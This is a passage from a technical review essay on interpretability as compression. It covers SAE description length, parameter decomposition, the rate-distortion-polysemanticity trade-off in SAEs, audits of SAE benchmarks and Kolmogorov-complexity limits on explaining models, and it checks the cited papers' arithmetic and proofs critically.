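Identifying one latent in a dictionary of D latents takes log₂ D bits. Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error and number of active latents, neither of which accounts for these bits.

Take two SAEs that each have 32 active latents, one with a dictionary of 16,384 and the other with 1,048,576. There are about 2³³⁰ ways to choose 32 latents from the smaller dictionary and about 2⁵²² ways to choose them from the larger one. If all choices are equally likely, naming the active latents takes about 330 bits in the first case and 522 in the second, before the sender has transmitted any strengths. (The formula above gives somewhat higher figures because it also pays for the order of the list, which doesn't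 matter.)

With 7 bits for each strength, the smaller SAE needs about 554 bits per vector. If the larger one reached the same error with only 28 active latents, it would look better on the usual comparison but would need about 658 bits. Its description would be shorter only with 23 or fewer active latents.

Judging SAEs by active latents and error alone therefore favours ever wider dictionaries. At the extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every vector in the dataset. It would use one latent at a time and make no errors, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing. The full two-part code penalises this SAE because it also counts the bits needed to describe the decoder. For about a billion vectors, naming an entry takes only 30 bits, but each entry is used once, so its 768 numbers add 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. Without the decoder, the lookup table's description would seem very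 short. The assumption that the decoder adds almost nothing to the total therefore fails for the lookup table, which the method is supposed to exclude.

### Understanding latents one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues think a readable explanation needs independent additivity as well as compression. This means that the explanation of a set of active latents should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one. For example, someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" separately also understands "big blue ball". Without this property, a reader might have to learn how every combination of latents behaves, which is far beyond human working memory.

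An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement because it adds up one direction per active latent. A more powerful nonlinear decoder could probably compress the activations further, but the requirement excludes it because its latents could change one another's meaning. Any extra bits the SAE needs are therefore due to requiring interpretability, though the paper doesn't measure how many there are.

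Under independent additivity, each latent also has its own code, so the total number of bits is the sum of the latents' entropies. This gives a rule for feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each property, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The reconstructions are the same, and the three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. Whether it takes fewer bits depends on how often A and B occur together.

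| Inputs with both A and B | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 active, 0.94 bit | 0.19 active, 0.95 bit |
| 8% | 0.20 active, 0.94 bit | 0.12 active, 0.69 bit |

Splitting saves bits when the combination is common enough to justify its own entry. This rule seems sensible, but a count of active latents doesn't provide it.

The number of bits and the number of active latents can also move in opposite directions. If half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds, separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits and average 0.5 active latents. A code that first sends "animal", and sends "bird or not" only when there is an animal, takes 1.5 bits but averages 0.75 active latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow trees of latents like this one because a reader can still understand each tree separately.

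However, counting bits latent by latent does not solve the relabelling problem, because the direct and mixed codes for three properties of a passage still take 3 bits each. The mixed code fails only because it breaks independent additivity, which the bit count does not measure.

### Which dictionaries had the shortest descriptions

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error, rounded the latents' strengths to about 5 bits, and added up the entropies.

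The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower SAEs with more active latents learned small fragments or diffuse patterns. Wider SAEs with few active latents learned shapes close to whole digits, much like memorised examples. The strokes seem to be the most natural parts of a digit, though this is the researchers' own judgement from a sample of latents on one simple dataset. The bits needed to describe the decoder are also not negligible, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images to spread them over. At 5 bits per number, every thousand latents would add about 65 bits per image, and if these were counted, a narrower SAE might give the shortest description.

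For language models, *Interpretability as Compression* offers only an illustrative calculation. An existing SAE for one layer of GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and about 65 active, takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 5,376. The paper gives 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. A reader commenting on the blog version could not reproduce this last figure, and the reply explained that it multiplies the bits needed to name the latent by 7, the number of bits used to record a latent's strength. The paper's formula adds those 7 bits, which gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also captures only 93% of the variance, while the calculation treats the alternatives as lossless.

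Another reader asked whether the rate-distortion curves of different SAEs cross, in which case the best SAE would depend on how much error the user permits. The reply was that they probably cross if all latents have the same precision, but that nobody had tested this rigorously.

### Adding the cost of interpretation

Since an SAE's description length omits the work of finding out what the latents mean, a natural next step is to add a term for it. Gauderis and colleagues do this with compositional description length. They treat a model as a diagram of connected parts and add up three lengths:

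1. the length of the diagram;
2. the length of a description of what each part computes, such as its weights;
3. the length of a description of how to translate the parts' behaviour into terms a person understands.

The first two make up the representation cost, which they call objective because it depends only on the model and how it is divided. The third is the interpretation cost, which they call subjective because it depends on the reader's goals, abilities and existing concepts.

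They then prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation itself. Anyone who has the diagram, the parts and the translation method can produce the explanation by applying the method. So sending all three is one way to send the explanation, and the shortest way can't be longer.

The bound is of limited use because lowering it does not necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. Gauderis and colleagues also show that dividing a model differently shortens the total only if the reduction in representation cost is at least as large as any increase in interpretation cost. This condition follows directly from the definition, and applying it requires a figure for interpretation cost, which they don't provide. Without one, a researcher has to rely on something like explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters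 in a capable model.

The paper gives a worked example but reports no experiments. A small linear classifier takes 64 input numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight adds 8 bits to the explanation, and each part or connection in the diagram adds 16. Described as a single block, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Divided into three parts, with an unnecessary connection from the animal pathway to the colour part, it takes 1,824. Removing that connection and its eight weights reduces the total to 1,744.

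Even the "objective" part of the total depends on the choice of code. The last step shortens the explanation however many bits the code assigns to weights and wiring, because it removes some of both. But the first step saves 384 bits of weights by adding seven elements to the diagram, so if each element took 55 bits instead of 16, the undivided block would be shorter.

### Decomposing the weights

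SAEs describe a network's activations, but the weights determine how the network computes one set of activations from another. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) apply minimum description length to the weights. They look for components, each with one value for every weight in the network. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A component is simpler if it is made of fewer rank-one matrices, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output.

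The method recovered known mechanisms in three toy models. In the model of superposition with five features and two neurons, it found one component per feature. These components pointed in almost exactly the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11% too small. In another network, which computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, it found a component for each function, although some components also included part of a second function. The results were similar but less clean when the same computation was spread over two layers.

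The method required too much computation for larger models and worked only with carefully chosen settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation and made the method more stable by working directly with rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A small additional network estimates which subcomponents are necessary for each input. Training then weakens the others by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. They still tested the method only on toy models.

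#### A small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The extended method also searches for the combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that do the most damage when weakened, and trains against those combinations.

This stricter test is meant to exclude another kind of lookup table. For every training input, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that input alone, then add one more component to make the total equal the original weights. Each input would need only one component, but the components would not explain how the network works. Requiring that unneeded components make no difference, in any combination and at any strength, rules this out. The requirement also seems to prevent feature splitting. When the researchers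 varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

The main decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits. Describing the subcomponents themselves takes far more, since each contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers. A full account of one token's processing would therefore involve some 300,000 to 800,000 numbers, which is far fewer than the roughly 28 million in the original matrices but still a lot to read.

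The short description also loses accuracy. The original model's loss was 2.71. With every subcomponent switched on, the loss was 2.72, but with only the needed ones it rose to 2.94, a level the original reached after about 12% of its training. This increase is distortion in the description, since the model itself performs as well as before. The decomposition was only partly robust. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so some supposedly unneeded subcomponents can still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can line up many small interference effects that would normally cancel, but they think much more robustness is possible.

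They are also unsure which description should be short. Their method shortens the list of weights used on each input, but they want to understand the computation those weights perform. They call the list a proxy for the computation and say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

The choice of receiver matters again when they group subcomponents into larger components. A receiver who wants descriptions of the whole dataset can get the dictionary first, and then needs only log₂ k bits to identify each of k groups. A receiver who wants to understand a single input needs the weights of each active group, so larger groups take more bits to describe. Their formula adds the two description lengths, with an adjustable weight on the second. The theory does not determine this weight, and they did not tune it carefully.

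### Whether shorter explanations help people

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length as a cheaper substitute for human ratings of explanations, but they did not check it against any ratings. The toy models used for parameter decomposition test whether a method finds the right mechanisms, not whether anyone understands them better as a result. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that longer descriptions tend to be harder to understand.

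The researchers tested readability automatically by giving a language model several inputs that activated a subcomponent and one intruder that did not, then asking it to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When the researchers ignored very weak activity, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the network's final output. So the inputs that activate a subcomponent usually have something recognisable in common, at least to a language model.

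The test examined one subcomponent at a time, but understanding how the model handles a token means following about 205 of them together. It also did not compare shorter and longer explanations of the same behaviour. None of these papers measured whether people understand shorter or longer explanations better when both are equally accurate.

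## The trade-off between rate, distortion and polysemanticity

An SAE can describe a network's activations briefly and accurately with latents that each mix several concepts, because neither squared error nor the number of active latents penalises mixing. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) treat mixing as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion, much as Blau and Michaeli did with the perceptual quality of images. They ask how much an SAE's rate or distortion must increase for each latent to represent a single concept.

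Using single-concept latents may make the explanation of the network longer or less accurate, but it does not change the network or its predictions.

### Measuring polysemanticity

The rate R is the average number of active latents per input, which is simpler than counting bits but leaves out the size of the dictionary. The distortion D is the average squared reconstruction error.

Polysemanticity is harder to define, because it depends on what counts as one concept. Mencattini and colleagues assume a known list of concepts, each with its own direction in activation space. An activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present in the input. If the SAE has m latents with directions d₁ to dₘ, and concept ℓ has direction v_ℓ, then

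P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − the largest value of cos²(dᵢ, v_ℓ) over all concepts ℓ).

A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0. An equal mix of two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 1/2 with each, so it scores 1/2, and an equal mix of four scores 3/4. P is the average score, so it is zero only when every latent points exactly along one concept.

The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is

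R*(D₀, P₀) = the lowest R of any SAE with D ≤ D₀ and P ≤ P₀.

The cost of purity at a permitted error D₀ is the difference between R*(D₀, 0) and the lowest rate with no limit on P.

### The general theorem

Mencattini and colleagues first prove that tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never lower the minimum rate at a given distortion, or the minimum distortion at a given rate. This is because every SAE that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. An ordinary rate-distortion curve never rises for the same reason.

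The proof needs no assumptions about the concepts, but it also doesn't use anything about polysemanticity. It would equally show that requiring the SAE to have an even number of latents can't lower the minimum rate, and that requirement may not raise it either.

The theorem therefore doesn't establish that requiring pure latents worsens the trade-off between rate and distortion. Suppose that no two concepts ever occur together and that the SAE has a latent for each one. Pure latents then reconstruct every input perfectly, with one active latent whenever a concept is present, and no SAE without biases can do better. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that purity doesn't worsen the trade-off for some data, but their claim that tightening monosemanticity is "never a free lunch" is stronger than what they prove.

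### The rate tax

To quantify the trade-off, they add several assumptions. The concepts' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each concept is either present or absent. An active latent adds one or more concepts to the reconstruction, each at full strength. The SAE has no biases, which are fixed amounts that an ordinary SAE can add to every reconstruction.

Consider a pure SAE in which no two latents stand for the same concept and each fires only when its concept is present. (Breaking either of these conditions only adds rate or error.) Suppose an input contains s concepts and the SAE writes r of them. Its rate on that input is r. Each of the s − r missing concepts adds 1 to the squared error, because the directions are perpendicular. The error and the rate therefore add up to s, and averaging over inputs gives

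D + R = the average number of concepts present.

A pure SAE has to activate one more latent for every unit of error it removes, while a mixed latent can remove two units at once if both of its concepts are present.

The rate tax follows from this law. Let D∞ be the lowest error that any SAE can reach with a rate of at most k, and suppose that no pure SAE reaches it within that rate. Let δ be the largest error, up to D∞, that some pure SAE has. Then every pure SAE that matches D∞ has a rate of at least

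(average number of concepts present) − δ,

which is more than k. The last part adds little, since the theorem assumes that no pure SAE matches D∞ within rate k. What the law contributes is the size of the gap.

### A case with three concepts

Suppose the inputs are recipes and the concepts are salt (i), pepper (j) and sugar (k). Sugar appears alone in 30% of recipes, salt and pepper appear together without sugar in another 30%, and 15% contain none of the three. The remaining five combinations (salt alone, pepper alone, salt with sugar, pepper with sugar, and all three) each account for 5%. Each concept is present in 45% of recipes, and the average recipe contains 1.35 concepts.

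An SAE with only two latents has to leave one concept out or merge two of them.

| Dictionary | Distortion D | Rate R | Polysemanticity P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two pure latents | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Salt and pepper" latent, active if either is present, plus sugar | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| "Salt and pepper" latent, active only if both are present, plus sugar | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Three pure latents | 0 | 1.35 | 0 |

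With two pure latents, the omitted concept adds 1 to the error in 45% of recipes. The joint latent makes an error only when exactly one of salt and pepper is present, which happens in 20% of recipes. It wrongly adds the missing one if it fires when either is present, and omits the present one if it fires only when both are. The error is the same under both rules, but the second activates the latent less often. Mencattini and colleagues use the second rule in their three-concept example. Under that rule, merging gives a lower rate and lower distortion than two pure latents.

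No pair of pure latents can reduce the error to 0.20, so matching the joint latent requires a third. If each of the three fires whenever its concept is present, the rate is 1.35. The law alone would permit a rate of 1.15 if the latents could stay inactive on just enough inputs to raise the error to 0.20. Depending on which firing rules an SAE can use, pure latents require between 0.15 and 0.55 more active latents per input at this error.

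### Co-occurrence or correlation

Merging salt with pepper gives a lower error than leaving out salt if pepper appears with salt more often than without it. Leaving out salt adds 1 to the error for every recipe with salt, while merging adds 1 for every recipe with exactly one of the two. Recipes with salt but no pepper add the same error either way, so only the recipes with pepper affect the comparison. In the example, 78% of these also have salt, so merging gives the lower error.

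Mencattini and colleagues conclude from inequalities like this one that the frequency of co-occurrence drives mixing, and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. Two independent concepts are uncorrelated, but the rule favours merging them if each is present in more than half of inputs. Conversely, if salt appeared in 1% of recipes overall but in 40% of those with pepper, the two would be strongly associated, yet the rule would still keep them separate.

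This conclusion seems to depend on the simplifying assumptions. Suppose salt and pepper each appear with probability p, and both appear with probability c. If latents can fire at partial strength, a joint latent can write half of each concept when only one is present. This reduces the error on that input from 1 to 1/2 and makes the average error p − c. Suppose also that a pure pepper latent is combined with a bias that always adds the amount p of salt. Its average error is then p − p². Merging now gives the lower error exactly when c > p², that is, when the concepts are positively correlated. In the recipe example, the error would fall from 0.20 to 0.10 for the merged pair and from 0.45 to about 0.25 for the pure latents.

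Experiments with ordinary SAEs, which have biases and partial strengths, fit this version better. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the latent learned one of them cleanly and the bias absorbed the other, at a strength equal to its probability. When the second concept appeared in 20% of the cases with the first and never without it, the latent mixed in some of the second, about a quarter as strongly as the first. Under the all-or-nothing rule there would be no mixing, because 20% is less than half. When the concepts tended to avoid each other, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second, which is impossible in the model of Mencattini and colleagues.

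So the simplified model probably understates how easily concepts mix but gives the right general reason for the mixing. Its authors conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data, not the architecture or the training method. That holds for an SAE already on the frontier, but one short of it could improve on all three measures at once. Nobody knows how far real SAEs are from the frontier.

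### Hedging, absorption and the wrong number of latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this kind of mixing feature hedging. It happens when an SAE has too few latents for the concepts in the data, and it lowers the reconstruction error. To look for it in language models, they added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new latents take over concepts that had been mixed in. They measured how much of the shift lay along the new latents' directions and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. In Gemma-2-2b, this measure of hedging fell steeply as the SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero.

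A wider dictionary makes a different kind of mixing worse. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2b that seems to mean "starts with S" and fires on most such words, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead and also supplies the "starts with S" direction. The researchers call this absorption, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

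Absorption lowers the rate without adding distortion. In a toy example, a general concept is present in 25% of inputs and a narrower one in 5%, always alongside the general one. Two pure latents for these concepts have a combined rate of 0.30. If the narrower latent encodes both concepts when it is active, and the general latent stays inactive on those inputs, the rate is 0.25 and the reconstruction is perfect. Pure latents can therefore require a higher rate even when there are enough latents for every concept.

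For an overseer, absorption is the more troubling of the two. A latent that appeared to track deceptive behaviour on nearly every example checked could still miss the cases that a more specific latent had absorbed, even if its direction were perfectly pure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, found that absorption generally worsens as dictionaries get larger, though only slightly with the Matryoshka design. That design requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input alone, so general concepts need their own latents. But that first part is in effect a narrow SAE, and it hedges more, according to Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso.

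The number of active latents matters as well as the size of the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used test data with 50 perpendicular concepts that had random correlations, and an average of 11 were present at a time. An SAE with 50 latents and an average of 11 active recovered the concepts exactly. With only 5 active, it mixed correlated concepts in every latent, but its squared error (2.73) was lower than that of the correct dictionary with the same limit of 5 active latents (4.88).

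This is probably the clearest measurement of how much error purity adds, since it compares the two dictionaries at the same rate. Using the correct dictionary raised the error by 79%. At the true average of 11, training produced the correct dictionary, so purity apparently added no error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for a simple case with two concepts, that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when too few latents may be active, so training that starts from it will move away.

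They suspect that most SAEs in use are in this position. In the two language models they studied, several signs suggested that about 200 active latents was suitable for the layers they tested, while many published SAEs use fewer than 100. If they are right, the usual preference for sparser SAEs has been making latents less pure.

SAEs with too many active latents also mixed concepts. At 18 active latents, many latents were still correct, but others had become mixtures. Polysemanticity in trained SAEs can therefore rise with the rate. This is consistent with the general theorem, because a better SAE with the same allowance could have left the extra latents off.

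### The synthetic experiment

Mencattini and colleagues tested their trade-off on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and an average of about 0.6 concepts present per input. They trained SAEs that keep only the k strongest latents on each input, with k from 1 to 8. They also added a penalty on mixing, varied its strength from 0 to 100, and repeated the training with seven random seeds. SAEs with lower polysemanticity had a worse rate-distortion frontier.

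Keeping only the SAEs below some level of P leaves fewer to choose from, so the shift could only go in this direction. The finding is the size of the gap, which suggests that the penalty forced a trade-off.

They also report that the frontier for pure SAEs is a staircase, as their theory predicts. A frontier drawn through a limited number of trained SAEs, with whole-number values of k, would probably look like a staircase anyway.

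The experiment also breaks the law's assumption that concept directions are perpendicular. Twenty directions in six dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so writing one concept partly writes others. Some of the extra error may come from this overlap, which would occur even if concepts never appeared together. The experiment is a fair illustration of the general trade-off under superposition, but it doesn't test the formula for the rate tax.

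### The audit of existing metrics

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers can't calculate P for a real SAE and use other scores instead. Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench, a widely used collection of these scores, to more than 200 SAEs.

Mencattini and colleagues propose a test for such scores. They take every pair of SAEs in which one is at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion, and better on at least one. They argue that the better SAE is more tightly constrained, so a faithful measure should rank it as more polysemantic. They then count how often each metric ranks the pair the other way, which should never happen with a faithful measure and would happen half the time with random scores. The table gives the results for SAEs trained on Gemma, for two designs: TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, and ReLU, the basic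 design with a sparsity penalty.

| Metric | What it checks | Wrong way, TopK | Wrong way, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a latent and predict when it fires? | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing latents remove chosen knowledge? | 76% | 79% |
| Disentanglement | Does an edit change one attribute and leave others alone? | 73% | 86% |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does removing a few latents remove a classifier's bias? | 61% | 86% |
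| Targeted probe perturbation | Does removing one class's latents harm only that class's classifier? | 53% | 86% |
| Isolation | Does an edit leave other attributes alone? | 52% | 78% |
| Absorption | Does a concept's main latent fail to fire where it should? | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | Do several latents share one concept? | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | Can a few latents detect a known concept? | 35% | 71% |

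They conclude that no widely used metric clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive one, is the most misleading.

#### Whether the theorem supports the test

The theorem compares the least polysemantic SAEs possible under two different budgets. The audit compares ordinary trained SAEs, which may be far from the minimum for their budgets. One of them may be worse than another on all three of rate, distortion and polysemanticity because it is a poor SAE.

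The recipe example contains such a pair. Suppose a badly trained SAE has one latent that fires if salt or sugar is present and another for pepper. Its error is 0.70, its rate is 1.25 and its polysemanticity is 0.25. An SAE with two pure latents has an error of 0.45, a rate of 0.90 and a polysemanticity of 0. The pure SAE is better on both rate and distortion, so it would have to be more polysemantic to pass the audit. Because it is less polysemantic, the true value of P would fail the audit on this pair.

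Comparing minimums would not repair the audit. In that version, a researcher would find the lowest score among all the SAEs that meet each budget, then check that this score never rises as the budget loosens. Every metric would pass, even one that gave each SAE a random number, because a looser budget admits every SAE that a tighter one does. A test that follows from the theorem therefore can't reject any metric, and the test that Mencattini and colleagues applied doesn't follow from it. They describe the audit as evidence of misalignment, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability, but their claim that it gives a necessary condition is still too strong for ordinary trained SAEs.

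Dictionary size is another, less surprising explanation for the 89%. The SAEs in SAEBench have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better and score better on automated interpretability. In many pairs, the SAE that is better on rate and distortion may just be the larger one. The rate does not include dictionary size, so the larger SAE appears more constrained even though it has more latents.

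Automated interpretability scores measure whether someone can describe a latent, which is useful to an overseer, but not whether the latent represents a single concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A language model could accurately describe it as "Socrates or Los Angeles" and predict its activity well, even though the latent mixes two concepts.

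#### Audits that use known answers

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, judged most of the same metrics by a nearly opposite standard. One requirement was that scores should improve as an SAE trains. In designs that fix the average number of active latents, training lowers distortion without changing the rate. By the reasoning in Mencattini and colleagues' audit, the later version should therefore be more polysemantic. A metric that improves steadily during training passes Chanin's audit but fails theirs.

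It is more reasonable to expect training to help early on, when an SAE's directions are close to random. But training can also move an SAE away from the correct dictionary when too few latents are active.

Chanin's other, more direct test uses a large artificial dataset from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), with 16,384 known concepts, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Because the true directions are known, Chanin could compare each metric with how closely 35 trained SAEs had recovered them. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 on tasks that combined concepts inside and outside the range an SAE of that size should cover. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than it gave 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

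The two audits agree that sparse probing is among the better metrics, which is mildly reassuring because their methods are so different. Automated interpretability needs real text, so Chanin could not run it on the artificial data, and its relation to true purity remains untested. P could be calculated on similar artificial data, which would show directly whether it rises or falls among trained SAEs as rate and distortion change.

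### What P leaves out

Even with a known list of concepts, a reader needs more than P. A dictionary in which every latent stood for salt would have a P of zero. The limit on distortion rules out this extreme, but milder duplication can go unnoticed. P also doesn't distinguish a latent for salt and pepper from one for Socrates and Los Angeles, although a reader would find the first much easier to understand.

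Another problem is that P weights every latent equally, however often it fires. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, and found that the ten that fire most often typically supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The latents that contribute most were also less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. If ten such latents in a dictionary of 65,536 were thorough mixtures and all the others were pure, P would be at most 0.00015, even though a reader would constantly encounter the mixed latents.

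They therefore recommend giving more weight to latents that contribute more, which would also improve P. They also found that sparser SAEs tend to concentrate more of their activation in a few latents. Among SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small, this held for 17 of the 18 combinations of design and dictionary size. It is unclear whether the extra sparsity separates concepts more finely or mostly stops minor latents from activating. If it mostly stops minor latents from activating, lowering the rate would make an explanation shorter but more dependent on the latents that are hardest to interpret.

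## Explaining a model with something simpler than the model

An SAE describes a network's activations, while a more direct kind of explanation replaces the whole network with a simpler function, such as a short list of rules, that gives nearly the same outputs. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) asks how closely a simpler function can match the original. Rao measures a function's simplicity by the length of the computer program needed to compute it, so that the answer can apply to every possible model and explanation.

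### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A table of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can produce it. A table of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 such tables and far fewer short programs, so most tables have no short program.

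K(g) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language also runs in another if you add an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on g. Compression gives only an upper bound on K(g), a difficulty DeMoss and colleagues also met in measuring the complexity of weights. No algorithm can calculate K(g) for every g, or show in general that a shorter program doesn't exist.

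### The complexity gap

Rao treats an explanation of a model f as another function g from the same inputs to the same outputs, and counts it as interpretable if K(g) is at most some limit k. Two quantities then describe the trade-off:

- ε(k) is the lowest error of any explanation with at most k bits.
- κ(δ) is the smallest number of bits with which some explanation keeps the error within δ.

These are two ways of reading the same curve, just as a rate-distortion curve gives either the distortion at a given rate or the rate at a given distortion. The error can be an average over a distribution of inputs or the largest error on any input.

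The central result is the complexity gap theorem. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g differs from f on at least one input. This is true almost by definition, because if g and f agreed everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

The theorem doesn't show how often the two functions differ. Suppose a model follows a one-line rule on every input except a hidden password, a particular random string of 1,000 bits. Any program for the model has to contain that string, so the model is about 1,000 bits more complex than the rule, even though the two differ on only one input.

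Rao also shows that the worst-case error is at least the smallest distance between any output of the model and a different possible output. For a classifier scored 0 for right and 1 for wrong, this bound is 1, which only restates that there is at least one mistake. If outputs can be any real number, other outputs lie arbitrarily close to the right one, so the bound is zero.

### Where the average-error claims fail

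According to Rao, the average error is also above zero for every explanation simpler than the model. This is false if some inputs never occur. Suppose the model f takes strings of 20 binary digits. It outputs 0 if the first digit is 0, and otherwise looks up its answer in a table of 524,288 random bits, so its complexity is about 524,288 bits. If every string that occurs starts with 0, a much simpler program that always outputs 0 has an average error of zero.

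The proof addresses this case but contains a mistake. It constructs a simpler function that agrees with f on the inputs that occur and follows an easy rule on the rest. Rao argues that this is a contradiction, because one could then describe f in fewer than K(f) bits by describing the simpler function and correcting its values on the other inputs. But the corrections also take bits, and in the example they take all 524,288. For discrete inputs, the claim holds only if every input has a nonzero probability. An explanation that has to cover only the inputs a model will receive can therefore be much simpler than the model, if someone knows which inputs those are.

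A further theorem states that, for random yes-or-no functions of n binary digits, every explanation up to nearly the length of the function's full output table (2ⁿ bits) has an error of at least 25%. But a program that stores 60% of the table and answers "no" everywhere else is wrong on only about 20% of inputs. The proof multiplies the number of short programs by the chance that a given one fits well, and this product is small only for programs shorter than about 18% of the table's length.

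Ordinary rate-distortion theory gives the correct figure, because a random table is a series of fair coin flips. Describing the table with 25% of its entries wrong takes only about 0.19 bits per entry. So a much weaker version of the theorem still holds, namely that no very short program comes close to matching a random table.

### The number of inputs

Rao's best-known kind of result concerns smooth functions with d numerical inputs between 0 and 1. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. To approximate one, divide the space of inputs into small cubes and store one value for each. The number of bits this takes is of order

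(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ),

which grows exponentially with d. With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the method needs 5 cells for one input, 64 for two and about a trillion for ten.

This shows that a table of that size is enough, but it doesn't show that an explanation has to be that long. Rao's lower bound, an error of order L × 2^(−k/d) for any k-bit explanation, can't hold for every Lipschitz function, because a tiny program can compute a constant function exactly. Even if the bound held, it would require only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to d.

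A counting argument proves that, for the hardest functions, explanation length grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the input space is divided into cells 0.2 wide, each cell can hold a bump of height 0.1 that points up or down. With ten inputs there are 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million, and each pattern of bumps is a different function. If the permitted error is slightly below 0.1, no explanation is close enough to two of these functions. Each pattern therefore needs its own explanation, so some functions need about 9.8 million bits.

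Trained networks are probably much easier to explain than the formula implies. The file that stores a network describes it exactly, so no explanation has to be longer than that file, however many inputs the network has. For a 784-pixel image with L/δ = 10, the formula gives more than 10⁷⁸⁴ bits, which is useless as an estimate. Rao also notes that the exponent is smaller if the data vary in fewer ways than there are inputs.

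Local explanations have to match the model only near one input, so they never need to be longer than global ones. Rao claims that their length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. This is correct when r is at most δ/L, because the output then barely changes and one number describes it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the region into about (Lr/δ)^d pieces and uses a program that returns the right value for each piece, but it omits the bits needed to store those values.

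### Short programs and readable ones

All these results also assume that a short program is readable. If a network learns chess by playing against itself from a fixed random seed, a program containing the training code and the seed can rebuild the network and run it. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of that program, even if the network has tens of millions of weights. By Rao's definition the program might count as a good explanation, but reading it wouldn't tell anyone why the network picks one move over another.

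Long descriptions can also be clear. A railway timetable fills a book and is hard to compress, but a passenger can look up a train without reading the rest.

The constant that depends on the programming language matters here too. Rao points out that it becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but explanations are supposed to be simple, and an interpreter can easily be longer than an explanation a person could read. In a language with the model built in as a single command, the model would have almost no complexity. Measured complexity, like usable information, therefore depends on what the reader already has.

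### The regulatory claim

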